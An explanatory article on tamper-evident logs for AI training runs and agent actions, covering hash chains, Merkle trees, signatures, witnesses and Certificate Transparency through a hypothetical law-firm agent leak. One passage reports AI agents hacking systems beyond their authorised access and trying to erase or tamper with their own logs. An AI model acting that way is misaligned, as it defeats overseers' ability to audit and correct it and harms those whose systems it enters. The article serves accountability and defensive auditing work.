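# Tamper-evident logging of AI training runs and agent actions

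## What is a tamper-evident log, and why keep one for AI?

A tamper-evident log is a record of events built so that anyone who checks it can detect later changes. The best-known examples record the certificates that identify websites. More recently, researchers have begun to build such logs to record how developers train AI models and what deployed AI agents do.

Suppose a law firm runs an AI agent, a program in which a language model reads a client's folder, summarises it and emails documents. A newspaper says that on 6 March the agent emailed it a confidential file from that folder. The firm denies this and produces the agent's log for March, which contains no such email. But the firm's own staff can edit the log, so it would look the same whether the agent never sent the file or somebody deleted the entry afterwards. Even if the firm is innocent, the log can't prove it. *Auditable Claims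 about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a similar constructed case in which the mail gateway, a server that every outgoing email must pass through, keeps its own list of deliveries.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard procedure computes from any data, whether a one-line email or a terabyte of training text. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash is always 256 bits long, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same data always gives the same hash, changing even one comma gives a different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find other data with the same hash. In Zhao's case, the gateway computes the hash of every attachment it delivers, so an auditor could hash the newspaper's copy of the file and compare the two values even though the gateway never kept the file.

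A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The check identifies the key but doesn't show that the person holding it was honest. In *NovaFabric*, which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

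A log is a list of entries in the order that software wrote them. In an ordinary log, the entries are lines in a file or rows in a database, and an administrator can change or delete one without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log links its entries with hashes, so changing an old entry also changes the latest hash. The party that stores the log signs a statement of the log's length and latest hash, called the signed head. An outsider who kept last month's signed head can check whether today's log is still consistent with it.

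### Tamper-evident is not tamper-proof

A tamper-evident log works like the foil under the lid of a medicine bottle, which shows the buyer that someone has opened the bottle but doesn't prevent it. The firm can still delete the whole log. It can also rewrite the log from the first entry, recompute every hash and sign the result again, and the new version will pass all its own checks. Someone outside the firm can detect the rewrite by comparing the new version with an older signed head they have kept.

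*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) makes this distinction for a program that records agents' actions on a user's own computer. The design stops an agent from altering past entries through the program, but a person with administrator rights can still halt the program, edit the underlying storage and rebuild the hashes. For a related reason, Zhao treats the claim that logs are "complete and tamper-proof" as one that evidence can only partly support. An auditor can check signatures and hashes against a head that another party holds, but no evidence can establish that nobody could have tampered with the log.

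Tamper-evident logging is much older than its use in AI. *How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) introduced linked timestamping. Schneier and Kelsey described secure logs for untrusted machines in 1999, and Crosby and Wallach described history trees in 2009. Certificate Transparency, the public logging of website certificates, dates from 2013. Later uses in AI include the audit trails of Ojewale and colleagues (January 2026), Zhang's program (February), *Auditable Agents* by Nian and colleagues (April) and NovaFabric (September).

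### Unchanged, complete and true

People who call a log "reliable" may mean that it has integrity, that it is complete or that it is true, and the difference matters when a log is disputed. A log has integrity if its entries are the same ones the keeper signed for earlier. It is complete if every event it should cover has an entry. It is true if events happened as the entries describe. Hashes and signatures help show that a log has integrity, but by themselves they don't show that it is complete or true.

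In Zhao's case, all the hashes and signatures in the agent's log for March verify, but the log may still be incomplete. It lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a member of staff may have used the same account. The firm may also have rewritten the whole log, since nobody outside the firm holds an earlier signed head to compare it with. Rechecking the hashes would not help determine which of these happened.

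Financial auditors have long treated the two questions separately. ISA 315, an international auditing standard that Zhao draws on, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books contain every event). To test completeness, an auditor starts from an independent source, such as a confirmation from a third party, and looks for the matching entry in the books. To test occurrence, the auditor starts from an entry in the books and looks for independent evidence of the event. Someone examining the law firm would check the gateway's list against the agent's log, then the log against the list.

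A tamper-evident log can pass verification even when its entries are false, as an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows. They added a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, to a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and usually writes its record. They then made the harness write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness computed the hashes over entries that were already wrong. Dai and colleagues name three ways a record can go wrong: omission, rewriting and fabrication. Checking the log against an outside copy of its signed head can catch any of these if they happen after the head was signed, but not if the harness introduces them while writing the entries.

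A record can also have gaps without anyone lying. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that the unmodified software left replies out of the saved records of 19 of 28 runs, for this reason or one other. Everything in such a record can be true, and nobody has altered it, but it is still incomplete, and a reader cannot tell that from the record alone.

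Brandes (2026) similarly concludes in *Record Sufficiency* that a false record of a decision, such as why a platform removed a post, can pass every mechanical check, and that establishing whether it is true requires something outside the record. Brandes tested the checks mainly on synthetic records, but this point hardly depends on the sample, because a check that reads only the record has nothing to compare it with.

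### What goes into the log

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run processes data in batches. For each batch, it measures how far the model's output is from the target and adjusts the weights slightly. At intervals, the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. A log of the run can hold hashes of the data and of each checkpoint, along with the code version and the settings. People later argue over these facts. For example, an author may want to know whether the data included a certain book, or a regulator may ask whether the company released the same model that testers examined. Developers already record their runs with experiment trackers such as MLflow, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that these tools record what the developer chooses to report.

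An agent is a model that calls tools through a harness. The model only produces output, some of which specifies a tool call, such as sending a given file to a given address. The harness runs the tool, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step. It also writes the record, which may contain the model's replies, the tool calls and their results, and any approval by a person. An entry that reads only "send email", with no recipient or hash of the attachment, would not help settle the dispute between the firm and the newspaper. The record also needs to identify versions. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that the model, prompts, tools and computing environment can each change on their own schedule, so any of them could be the cause of a wrong output.

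Training steps are calculations, so an auditor with the data and enough computing power can try to rerun them from the record. But an email sent by an agent has already gone, and asking the model the same question again may produce a different answer, so the auditor has to rely more on the record written at the time. Even a full record of an agent's actions may show only that a user's account confirmed an email, not what the user understood or intended.

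### The parties

The operator is the organisation that trains the model or runs the agent, here the law firm. The log keeper stores the log and signs its heads. It is often the operator but can be an outside company. A witness is an independent party that confirms the log has only grown since its last check, then countersigns the new head. It does not need to know what happened on 6 March, and usually will not. The auditor has to find that out, typically months later, from whatever records survive.

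The affected person is whoever bears the consequences, in this case the client whose file reached a newspaper. Affected people rarely hold any records. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people affected by some kinds of decisions can ask what part a high-risk AI system played in those decisions, but the answer can be no better than the records behind it. Zhang goes further and argues that individuals should have a right to a complete and verifiable record of every action an agent takes on their own hardware. In that case, the same person may be the operator, log keeper and affected person, which removes the conflict of interest but leaves no outsider to vouch for the log.

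### Why editable logs are no longer enough

Programmers have mostly kept logs to find their own mistakes. The writer and reader of a log wanted the same thing, so an editable file was good enough. It is no longer good enough when the log is used as evidence about its writer. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, and outsiders will want to use such logs to judge the conduct of the companies that wrote them.

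Few current tools offer those outsiders anything to check. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider can verify without trusting the software that ran the agent, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the software that ran the agent also wrote the log. The other thirteen kept no such log. These results come from a language model that read the source code. A second model, from another vendor, also found no framework with a verifiable record, but the human annotators who reviewed a sample of the audit did not check this property. On 4 June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven commercial and open-source tools for tracing agents and found that none offered cryptographic tamper evidence for stored traces. This second finding is weaker evidence because Seyedkazemi Ardebili develops an alternative and did not test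 the products.

People do manipulate records when they have a reason to. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Some respondents described coworkers adjusting the timing or content of records, putting events into favourable categories, or falsifying entries outright.

An AI agent may also interfere with the record of its own actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the technical report that accompanied the post in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but said that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is the operator's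 account of its own logs and covers only the attempts the operator noticed. A later report by the security firm Asymmetric Security, which AFP covered in The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, described agents trying to erase traces of their activity after gaining unauthorised access to government websites. Asymmetric could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate.

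The same incident also shows why separately kept records are useful. Hugging Face had detected the theft of certain credentials and replaced two of them before it knew who the attacker was. When OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere, the two companies compared their findings and the credentials matched, so neither had to rely on the other's log alone.

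Outside investigators are usually in a weaker position because they depend on the operator for records. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants independent researchers to have access to complete transcripts, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The researchers could check those transcripts for alterations only if someone other than the operator already held a signed head, or a copy, before the dispute began.

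## How do hash chains, Merkle trees and signatures expose a changed record?

An auditor who holds an old signed head can detect a rewritten log because the latest hash depends on every entry before it. The simplest way to build this dependence is a hash chain. Each time the software adds an entry, it joins the previous hash to the new entry and hashes the result:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)
```

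Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the two bars mean "joined end to end", and h_i is the hash that the software stores with entry i. The first entry has nothing before it, so the chain starts from a fixed value, h0, such as a row of zeros.

### A chain of four entries

Suppose the law firm's agent did email the file to the newspaper, and its harness recorded the email along with three other steps. In this table, four invented characters stand in for each 64-character hash, and h0 is 0000.

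| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the client's folder | h1 = 3fa1 |
| 2 | Emailed the file to the newspaper | h2 = 9c07 |
| 3 | Wrote a summary of the folder | h3 = b52e |
| 4 | Emailed the summary to the client | h4 = 61d8 |

To check the log, an auditor's software starts from 0000 and recomputes each hash in turn. If all four match the stored values, the chain is valid.

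Now an employee edits entry 2 to name the client as the recipient instead of the newspaper. The software recomputes h2 from 3fa1 and the edited entry and gets e4b0. The log still has 9c07, so the check fails at entry 2. The employee could replace the stored 9c07 with e4b0, but the check would then fail at entry 3, because H(e4b0 || entry 3) is 17cc and the log has b52e. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 would also break a link.

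But the employee can also recompute h3 and h4. Every link then matches, although the chain ends in 0d93 instead of 61d8. Anyone can compute H without a secret, and a laptop can redo thousands of entries in under a second.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, because nothing has to be recomputed. If the employee deletes entry 4 and its hash, the other three entries form a valid chain that ends in b52e. Any opening stretch of a valid chain is also valid, so a truncated log looks just like a log that was always shorter. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, describe both weaknesses in the audit log of their own program, which screens plans for editing genomes. Their program can therefore check a log against a final hash and a number of entries kept elsewhere. Anyone who had noted "four entries, 61d8" in March would detect both the rewrite and the missing entry.

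### Keys, signatures and timestamps

A secret key prevents people who can edit the log but don't have the key from recomputing the chain after a change. The standard method, HMAC, computes a code from a key and a message, and nobody without the key can feasibly produce the right code for a different message. If the firm builds its chain with HMAC, the employee who edits entry 2 can't compute the new h2. They can still delete entry 4, because the codes for the first three entries remain correct. The logging software also needs the key to add entries, so anyone who controls the machine can usually get it. The auditor needs the same key to check the codes, so the firm could accuse the auditor of forging them.

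Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, dealt with the case where an attacker captures the machine. Their method protects the entries from before the break-in by changing the key after each entry and destroying the old one. *waxseal*, an open-source logging library for AI agents, uses a version of it that works like this:

```
seal_i  = HMAC(K_i, h_i)
K_(i+1) = H(K_i), then erase K_i
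```

Before logging starts, the auditor stores a copy of K1 away from the machine and can later derive every other key from it. An attacker who breaks in after entry 3 finds only K4. They can't reverse the hash function to recover K3, so they can't seal an edited version of any of the first three entries. The changing key also exposes truncation. After four entries the machine holds K5, so if the log contains only three, the auditor knows one is missing.

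This method can't protect entries written after the break-in, because the attacker then has the current key and can compute all later ones. According to the waxseal documentation, the library also can't wipe old keys from memory because it is written in Python. K1 is the bigger problem in the dispute with the newspaper, because whoever holds it can rebuild and reseal the entire log. If the firm kept a copy of K1, the changing keys don't protect the newspaper against the firm, though they still protect the firm against an intruder. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) instead assume that the log keeper may be dishonest from the first entry.

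Digital signatures remove the need to share a secret, because the public key lets an auditor check a signature but not forge one. If the firm has signed the head "four entries, 61d8", it can still rewrite the log and sign "four entries, 0d93". But anyone who obtains both heads can prove that the firm's key signed two different histories of the same length, which the firm could explain only by claiming that the key was stolen. Signing is slow compared with hashing. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, signatures took 83% of the processing time for each new entry. The prototype could add 1,750 entries per second when it signed after every entry, and they estimated that it could add about 17,000 if it signed after every sixteenth. Log keepers therefore often sign a head at intervals instead of signing each entry.

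A trusted timestamp adds evidence of when a head existed. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, the firm sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement pairing the hash with the current time. If the firm timestamps 61d8 on 7 March and rewrites the log in April, it can only get an April timestamp for the new head, 0d93. However, the March timestamp doesn't show that 61d8 was the only head at the time. A firm that expected trouble could have timestamped both versions on 7 March, kept both statements and later produced whichever suited it.

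That plan fails if the client, or anyone else outside the firm, received the signed head on 7 March, because the firm then has to produce a log that matches it. The firm could still give different heads to different people if they don't compare them. An outside copy protects only the entries that its head covers. If the firm sends out a head every midnight, an employee can edit the day's entries undetected until then. Someone also has to check the log against the outside copy. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log keeper who knows nobody will ever check a particular head can change anything that head covers. They suggest that auditors could check heads at random, which would almost certainly catch a keeper who tampered regularly.

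### A tree of eight entries

To check a single entry in a chain, an auditor must recompute every link from that entry to the head. Crosby and Wallach calculate that for a random entry in a log of 80 million, the log keeper would have to send 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. With a Merkle tree, the log keeper needs to send only a few dozen hashes.

Suppose the firm's log has grown to eight entries. The software hashes each entry to get L1 to L8, then hashes these in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains:

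```
                       root
                /                \
           N1234                  N5678
          /     \                /     \
       N12       N34          N56       N78
      /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
     L1   L2   L3   L4      L5   L6   L7   L8
```

So N12 is H(L1 || L2), N1234 is H(N12 || N34), and the root is H(N1234 || N5678). If somebody edits entry 2, L2 changes, and so do N12, N1234 and the root. The other eleven hashes stay the same. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, which introduces the log software Trillian, shows the same effect in a tree of four records. In a log of this kind, the signed head contains the root instead of the latest hash.

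Now suppose the client holds the signed head for all eight entries and asks the firm to prove that the log contains entry 2. The firm sends the entry and an inclusion proof of three hashes: L1, N34 and N5678. The client's software works up the tree from the entry:

```
L2    = H(entry 2)
N12   = H(L1 || L2)
N1234 = H(N12 || N34)
root  = H(N1234 || N5678)
```

If the result matches the root in the signed head, the log contains entry 2 exactly as the firm sent it. To pass off a different entry, the firm would have to find other data with the same hash, which isn't feasible. The client sees none of the other seven entries, which may concern other clients.

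Real systems add a safeguard to this calculation. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling put a byte with value 0 before each entry and a byte with value 1 before each pair of hashes, then hash the result. Without these bytes, the firm could present the data N12 || N34 as an entry. Because this data hashes to N1234, the firm could "prove" that the log contained this meaningless entry by sending just N5678.

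A consistency proof shows that the firm has only added entries to the end of the log since an earlier head. Suppose the client also received a signed head when the log had four entries and its root was N1234. To show that the log of eight extends the log of four, the firm sends a single hash, N5678, and the client computes H(N1234 || N5678). If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged, because the old root is one of the two inputs to the new one. If the firm had edited entry 2 after issuing the earlier head, the new tree would have a different hash in place of N1234, and the firm could not feasibly find a hash to send that made the client's result match.

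The proof is this short only because the first four entries fill exactly half of the tree. If the client's old head covered three entries, the rule in Laurie and colleagues would give a proof of four hashes: L3, L4, N12 and N5678. The client would use N12 and L3 to rebuild the old root, then add L4 and N5678 to rebuild the new one. A consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log2(n)⌉ + 1 hashes.

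Between checks, the client needs to store only the length and root from the last signed head it accepted. In the routine described in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), the client fetches the latest signed head, requests a consistency proof between the stored head and the new one, and replaces the stored head only if the proof passes. If the firm ever shows this client a false version of the log, it has to keep extending that version for as long as the client keeps checking, because the real log would fail the next consistency proof.

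Neither kind of proof can show that an entry is absent from the log, which is what the law firm claimed about the email. A short proof can show that the log contains entry 2, but an auditor normally needs all the entries to show that it contains no email to the newspaper. The auditor's software rebuilds the root from the entries, compares it with the signed head and then searches the entries for the email.

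Crosby and Wallach offer a way to check that a list of entries is complete that takes less work, for questions that the log keeper anticipates. The software flags certain entries, such as emails to outside addresses, and every hash above a flagged entry in the tree also carries the flag. The flags go into the hash calculations, so the keeper can't remove one later without detection. An auditor who asks for all the flagged entries gets them along with the top hashes of the branches that the keeper left out, and can check that none of those branches carries a flag. The method depends on the software flagging each entry correctly when it arrives, and it can't reveal events that never reached the log.

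### How long the proofs are

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root, so its length grows logarithmically, by one hash each time the number of entries doubles. Eight entries need three hashes, 10,000 need up to 14, and 80 million need up to 27. Zhang reports proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 agent actions, which equals 14 SHA-256 hashes of 32 bytes each. A proof for a log of 80 million entries would take up to 864 bytes.

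Crosby and Wallach's often-quoted figure of 3 KB for 80 million entries is more than three times as large because their proofs contain more. Their self-contained proofs average 3,100 bytes, and each includes a path to the entry in question and another to the newest entry in the log, which can require up to 54 hashes instead of 27. They used SHA-1, whose hashes are only 20 bytes long, but each hash also came with 20 bytes of searchable attributes, such as the time and machine name. The hashes and attributes account for at most 2,160 bytes, and the rest is presumably the entry itself and the file format. A bare inclusion proof with SHA-1 would need about 540 bytes.

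The 80 million entries were also not all distinct, because Crosby and Wallach collected four million from thirteen servers in their department and replayed them twenty times. The repetition hardly affects the length of the proofs, which depends mainly on the number of entries. Their prototype could produce 8,600 proofs per second for recent entries still in memory, but only 32 per second for random entries across the whole log, because it had to fetch them from disk. Even the slower rate is fast enough for an investigator who wants to check a few hundred old actions.

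Hash functions can become insecure over time. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but in 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical way to create two different messages with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest log keeper might use such a method to prepare two versions of an entry, log one and swap in the other years later, and every hash in the log would still match. If a log has to serve as evidence for decades, its keeper needs to move to a newer hash function before the old one is broken.

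### Testing the layers on an agent's log

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a September preprint, measures what hash chains and Merkle trees each contribute when used together. Its program records every tool call an agent makes, including the action the model proposed, any approval by a person, the command that ran and its result. It links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over every batch of 100. It then chains the batch roots together and writes each chained root to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Writing the roots there is a form of anchoring, which means placing a log's head with a party or medium that the log keeper doesn't control.

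They simulated a log of 10,000 events and attacked it at the last two events and at eight others spread through the log. At each of these ten positions, they tried editing the event, deleting it and swapping it with a neighbour. They also tried forking the log, which means writing a second version that has the same beginning but continues differently. The table shows how many of the ten attacks of each type their verifier detected.

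| Attack | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle batches | Chain, batches and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reorder | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fork | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Without a hash chain, the verifier detected nothing. With only the chain, it missed edits to the last event and deletion of that event, because each event stores the hash of the previous event but not its own. Adding Merkle batches let the verifier detect these changes, because the program had stored a hash of the last event when it sealed the final batch. Both versions of a forked log are valid on their own, so the verifier could detect a fork only by comparing it with the anchored roots of the original. The verifier raised no false alarms in any setup.

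These results are mostly what the design predicts, and the attacks were not very sophisticated. The verifier caught the edit in the middle of the chain only because the attack left the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who recomputed them, like the employee who turned 61d8 into 0d93, would have passed the chain check at every position. The last of the 10,000 events also completed a batch. In a running log, up to 99 of the newest events would be waiting for their batch to close, and the Merkle tree would not yet protect them. Any outside party who held the original roots could have made the same comparison as the fork test, so the test doesn't show that a blockchain is necessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test signed heads or time-stamping authorities as alternatives.

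The full system added about 27 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 240 bytes per event to plain logging, which is negligible compared with sending an email or querying a database. Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, and the full system took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. The paper's abstract describes the full system as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but its detailed measurements show that these are totals. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the program had to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction.

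Using measured usage and assumed prices, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the blockchain fees for 100,000 events at $2.30 on a low-cost network that runs on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Almost all their workloads were synthetic. The only real data were 38 events from five runs of the coding harness SWE-agent. They used these events to check speed but not to test tampering, and the full system added about 14 microseconds.

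### False alarms

A failed check shows that the data have changed since the software hashed them, but not that anyone meant to deceive. One common cause is serialisation, the step that turns a record into bytes for hashing. JSON, a popular text format for logs, allows many ways to write the same record. Programs may put the recipient before or after the subject, write an amount as 10 or 10.0, or store an accented letter as one character or as a plain letter followed by a separate accent. A person would read these versions as the same record, but each gives a different hash. If the law firm moves its log to a new database that rewrites every record in its own style, every entry could fail the check.

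The usual remedy is a canonical format, which allows only one way to write each record. Bindschaedler and colleagues used deterministic CBOR, a compact binary format with fixed rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers. In their tests it took a median of 6.0 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for JSON, although they changed the structure of the records at the same time. Another remedy is to keep the original bytes instead of re-encoding the record, so that the auditor hashes exactly what the software hashed.

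Whoever builds a Merkle tree and whoever audits it must similarly agree on its shape, because the number of entries in most logs isn't a power of two. With seven entries, Laurie and colleagues carry the unpaired hash up the tree, Crosby and Wallach pair it with an empty marker, and Bindschaedler and colleagues pair it with a copy of itself. The same seven entries would therefore have three different roots, and an auditor who used the wrong rule would conclude that somebody had changed the log.

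Changes to the record format can also cause false alarms. Waxseal's developer describes two incidents that shaped the library. First, a company's production system began to include extra fields in its hashes without marking which entries used the old rule, so every older entry failed verification although nobody had changed it. Then, in August 2026, a release of beads, an agent-memory tool, accidentally included a database change. Users who went back to the previous version could not open the database, because that version didn't recognise the new format, unless they turned off the safety check. Both accounts come from the developer and also advertise the library, but the first failure is easy to reproduce, because hashing an old entry with extra fields gives a different hash.

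*waxseal* avoids the problem by hashing the content of each entry separately and putting that hash in a short header, along with the time, the previous hash and a fingerprint of the header's format. The chain covers only the headers, so developers can change what they record without affecting older entries. If the verifier doesn't recognise a header's format, it reports the entry as "unverifiable" rather than tampered with.

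That distinction is useful in a dispute, but an auditor can't treat "unverifiable" as a pass. According to the library's documentation, the verifier still checks the numbering and the links to earlier entries, but doesn't compare an entry's hashes if the entry's format is unknown. Somebody who edited the email to the newspaper could therefore label the entry with an invented format, which the auditor might attribute to a software update. The auditor would need to find the software version that wrote the entry and rerun the check with the right format. If no such version exists, the unknown format is evidence of tampering.

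## Who should keep the log, and how is the keeper checked?

The law firm keeps its own log and holds the key that signs the heads, so it can rewrite the log and sign the new version. It can also show different versions to different people, which is called a split view. Outsiders can catch the firm by comparing the signed heads they received. They can also ask for someone else to keep the log, but then they need a way to check that keeper.

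### A split view with two auditors

Suppose the firm wants its insurer to pay for the leak and its client to believe there was no leak. It writes two logs that differ only in entry 2 and signs a head for each with the same key. The table gives the length and shortened root in each head.

| | Client's auditor | Insurer's auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 | Emailed the file to the client | Emailed the file to the newspaper |
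| Head on 7 March | 8 entries, 7d15 | 8 entries, a3f8 |
| Head on 14 March | 12 entries, 40be | 12 entries, c921 |

Each auditor can ask for inclusion proofs and for a consistency proof between the two heads in their column. These proofs will all pass, because each version is a valid log. But when the auditors compare their heads for 7 March, they will have two statements, signed with the firm's key, that give different roots for a log of eight entries. They can show these statements to anyone without revealing any entries.

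The comparison takes more work if the heads cover logs of different lengths. Suppose the client's auditor kept only the head for 7 March and the insurer's auditor kept only the one for 14 March. The roots, 7d15 and c921, would differ even if the firm were honest, because the log grew by four entries in between. The auditors can ask the firm for a consistency proof between the two heads. The firm can't produce one, but it may blame a technical fault. If the insurer's auditor has all twelve entries, the auditors can check the heads without the firm's help. Hashing all twelve gives c921, as signed, but hashing the first eight gives a3f8 instead of 7d15, so the firm must have signed two incompatible logs.

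### Witnesses

The two auditors may not know about each other, so a witness does the comparison for them. It stores the last head it countersigned for each log. When the firm signs a new head, it sends that head to the witness with a consistency proof from the stored one. The witness countersigns the new head if the proof is valid. A witness that has countersigned "8 entries, 7d15" will refuse "8 entries, a3f8". It will also refuse "12 entries, c921", because no valid proof connects that head to 7d15. Auditors who accept only heads with this countersignature will therefore see the same log.

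The firm might bribe or hack one witness, so auditors can require countersignatures from at least k of n witnesses. An honest witness countersigns only one version, so the firm needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to get both versions accepted. With five witnesses, raising the threshold from three to four raises the number of dishonest witnesses needed from one to three, but it also means that any two witnesses going offline would block new heads. A threshold of half the witnesses or fewer gives no protection, because the firm can show each version to a different half.

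Witnesses take few resources to run because they handle only heads and short proofs and never receive the client's files. Sigsum, an open-source transparency log, relies on witnesses, and log keepers have begun to form networks that share the same witnesses across many logs.

A witness cannot detect changes made to the log before it received its first head. If the firm rewrote its log on 10 March and first approached a witness on 11 March, the witness would countersign the rewritten log from then on. The firm could also present its two versions as separate logs with different names and keys. Auditors therefore have to agree in advance which name and key belong to the agent's log.

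### Certificate Transparency

The main precedent for checking log keepers is Certificate Transparency. A website's certificate identifies the site's public key, and browsers accept the certificate if an authority they trust has signed it. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked may give a stranger a certificate for a bank's website. Certificate Transparency helps the bank discover such a certificate but doesn't prevent it from being issued.

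Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends it to several public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, traditionally within a fixed time called the maximum merge delay. Browsers that enforce the system reject a certificate unless it comes with enough promises from logs that the browser's maker has approved. Services called monitors read every entry in the logs and alert website owners to certificates they didn't request.

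Browsers refuse unlogged certificates, which gives authorities a strong reason to take part. According to DigiCert, a certificate authority that also runs logs, Google has required logging for the most strictly vetted certificates since 2015 and for other public certificates since April 2018. In December 2025, authorities were switching to new logs. Within a week, Andrew Ayer, a software engineer who founded a monitoring company, found sixteen authorities that had made mistakes. Some or all major browsers rejected the resulting certificates, he reported in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025). An agent's email, however, reaches the newspaper even if nobody logs it.

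Browser makers also check the logs. Google requires the logs that its Chrome browser accepts to be available 99% of the time and to have consistent contents at all times (Acer 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). Its monitor checks in near real time that the logs are online, contain the certificates their operators promised to include and have consistent trees. Google's engineers aim to respond to an incident within 24 hours.

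### How a log failed

On 30 June 2021, this monitoring found a fault in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) traced it to a single flipped bit in the hash of one entry, at a tree size of 65,562,066. The log had built the wrong hash into its tree and signed tree heads that covered it. Anyone who downloaded the entries and rebuilt the tree got a different root from the signed one.

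DigiCert could not repair the log. Correcting the hash would have contradicted the heads DigiCert had already signed, and keeping it would have required finding an entry that matched, which is infeasible. Ayer contrasted this with an earlier fault in a log called Nimbus 2018, where the tree was right and the keeper only had to correct the entries it returned. Google retired Yeti 2022 from Chrome.

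Ayer attributed the failure to a hardware error or a cosmic ray, and wrote in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that it would not affect web users or website operators. Certificate authorities must send each certificate to several logs, as DigiCert (2020) explained when it retired another log, so the system can continue without one of them. A law firm whose only log suffered the same fault would have no second log, and would have to persuade its client that the fault was accidental.

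Most failures have had similarly innocent causes. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases the log never added a certificate it had promised to add, in four it signed inconsistent heads, and one involved a stolen private key. The causes he lists are mostly poor storage design and delays in adding entries, and none is a keeper who set out to deceive. Four causes remain unknown, though he thinks they were probably delays too. Two inconsistent heads are good evidence that something went wrong, but this record gives an auditor reason to look for a software fault before alleging fraud.

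### Tile-based logs

Newer logs remove one common cause of failure. Older logs promise to include a certificate and add it to the tree later. Let's Encrypt (2025), a non-profit certificate authority, reports that several important logs missed their deadlines for adding certificates. In 2023, Filippo Valsorda proposed a design, now called the Static CT API, in which the log adds the certificate before it replies. Chrome accepts these logs if their merge delay is a minute or less.

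The new logs publish their trees as plain files called tiles. Readers download the tiles they need and work out proofs themselves, so the keeper doesn't have to run a database that answers every request. Adoption is well under way. In November 2025, *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) opened a debate on whether Chrome should still require each certificate to carry a promise from at least one older log. Let's Encrypt has since made its older logs for 2026 read-only before closing them, as announced in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*.

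The monitoring service MerkleMap objects that readers can no longer request a proof from a log by sending a hash, and must download several files to get a range of entries. It also complains that Google is using Chrome's market share to impose the design without going through a standards body. MerkleMap has an interest in this, since it bears some of the extra work, but its second point matters for anyone copying the system, because someone has to decide which logs to accept, and here a few browser makers do. Feisty Duck, which publishes a security newsletter, says that only five organisations run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates.

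### SCITT

Certificate Transparency logs accept only certificates. RFC 9943, an internet standard published in June 2026, extends the idea to signed statements about almost anything. The standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), defines SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Birkholz and colleagues wrote it for software supply chains, with statements such as "this program passed a malware scan", but the format doesn't depend on the subject.

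The law firm could use it to place its heads outside its own control. Every midnight, the firm writes a statement such as "Agent log, 7 March: eight entries, root a3f8", adds the subject and its own name as issuer, and signs it. The firm sends this signed statement to a transparency service, which keeps an append-only log of such statements. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts, such as which issuers it recognises. It then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. The client's auditor can check the receipt offline.

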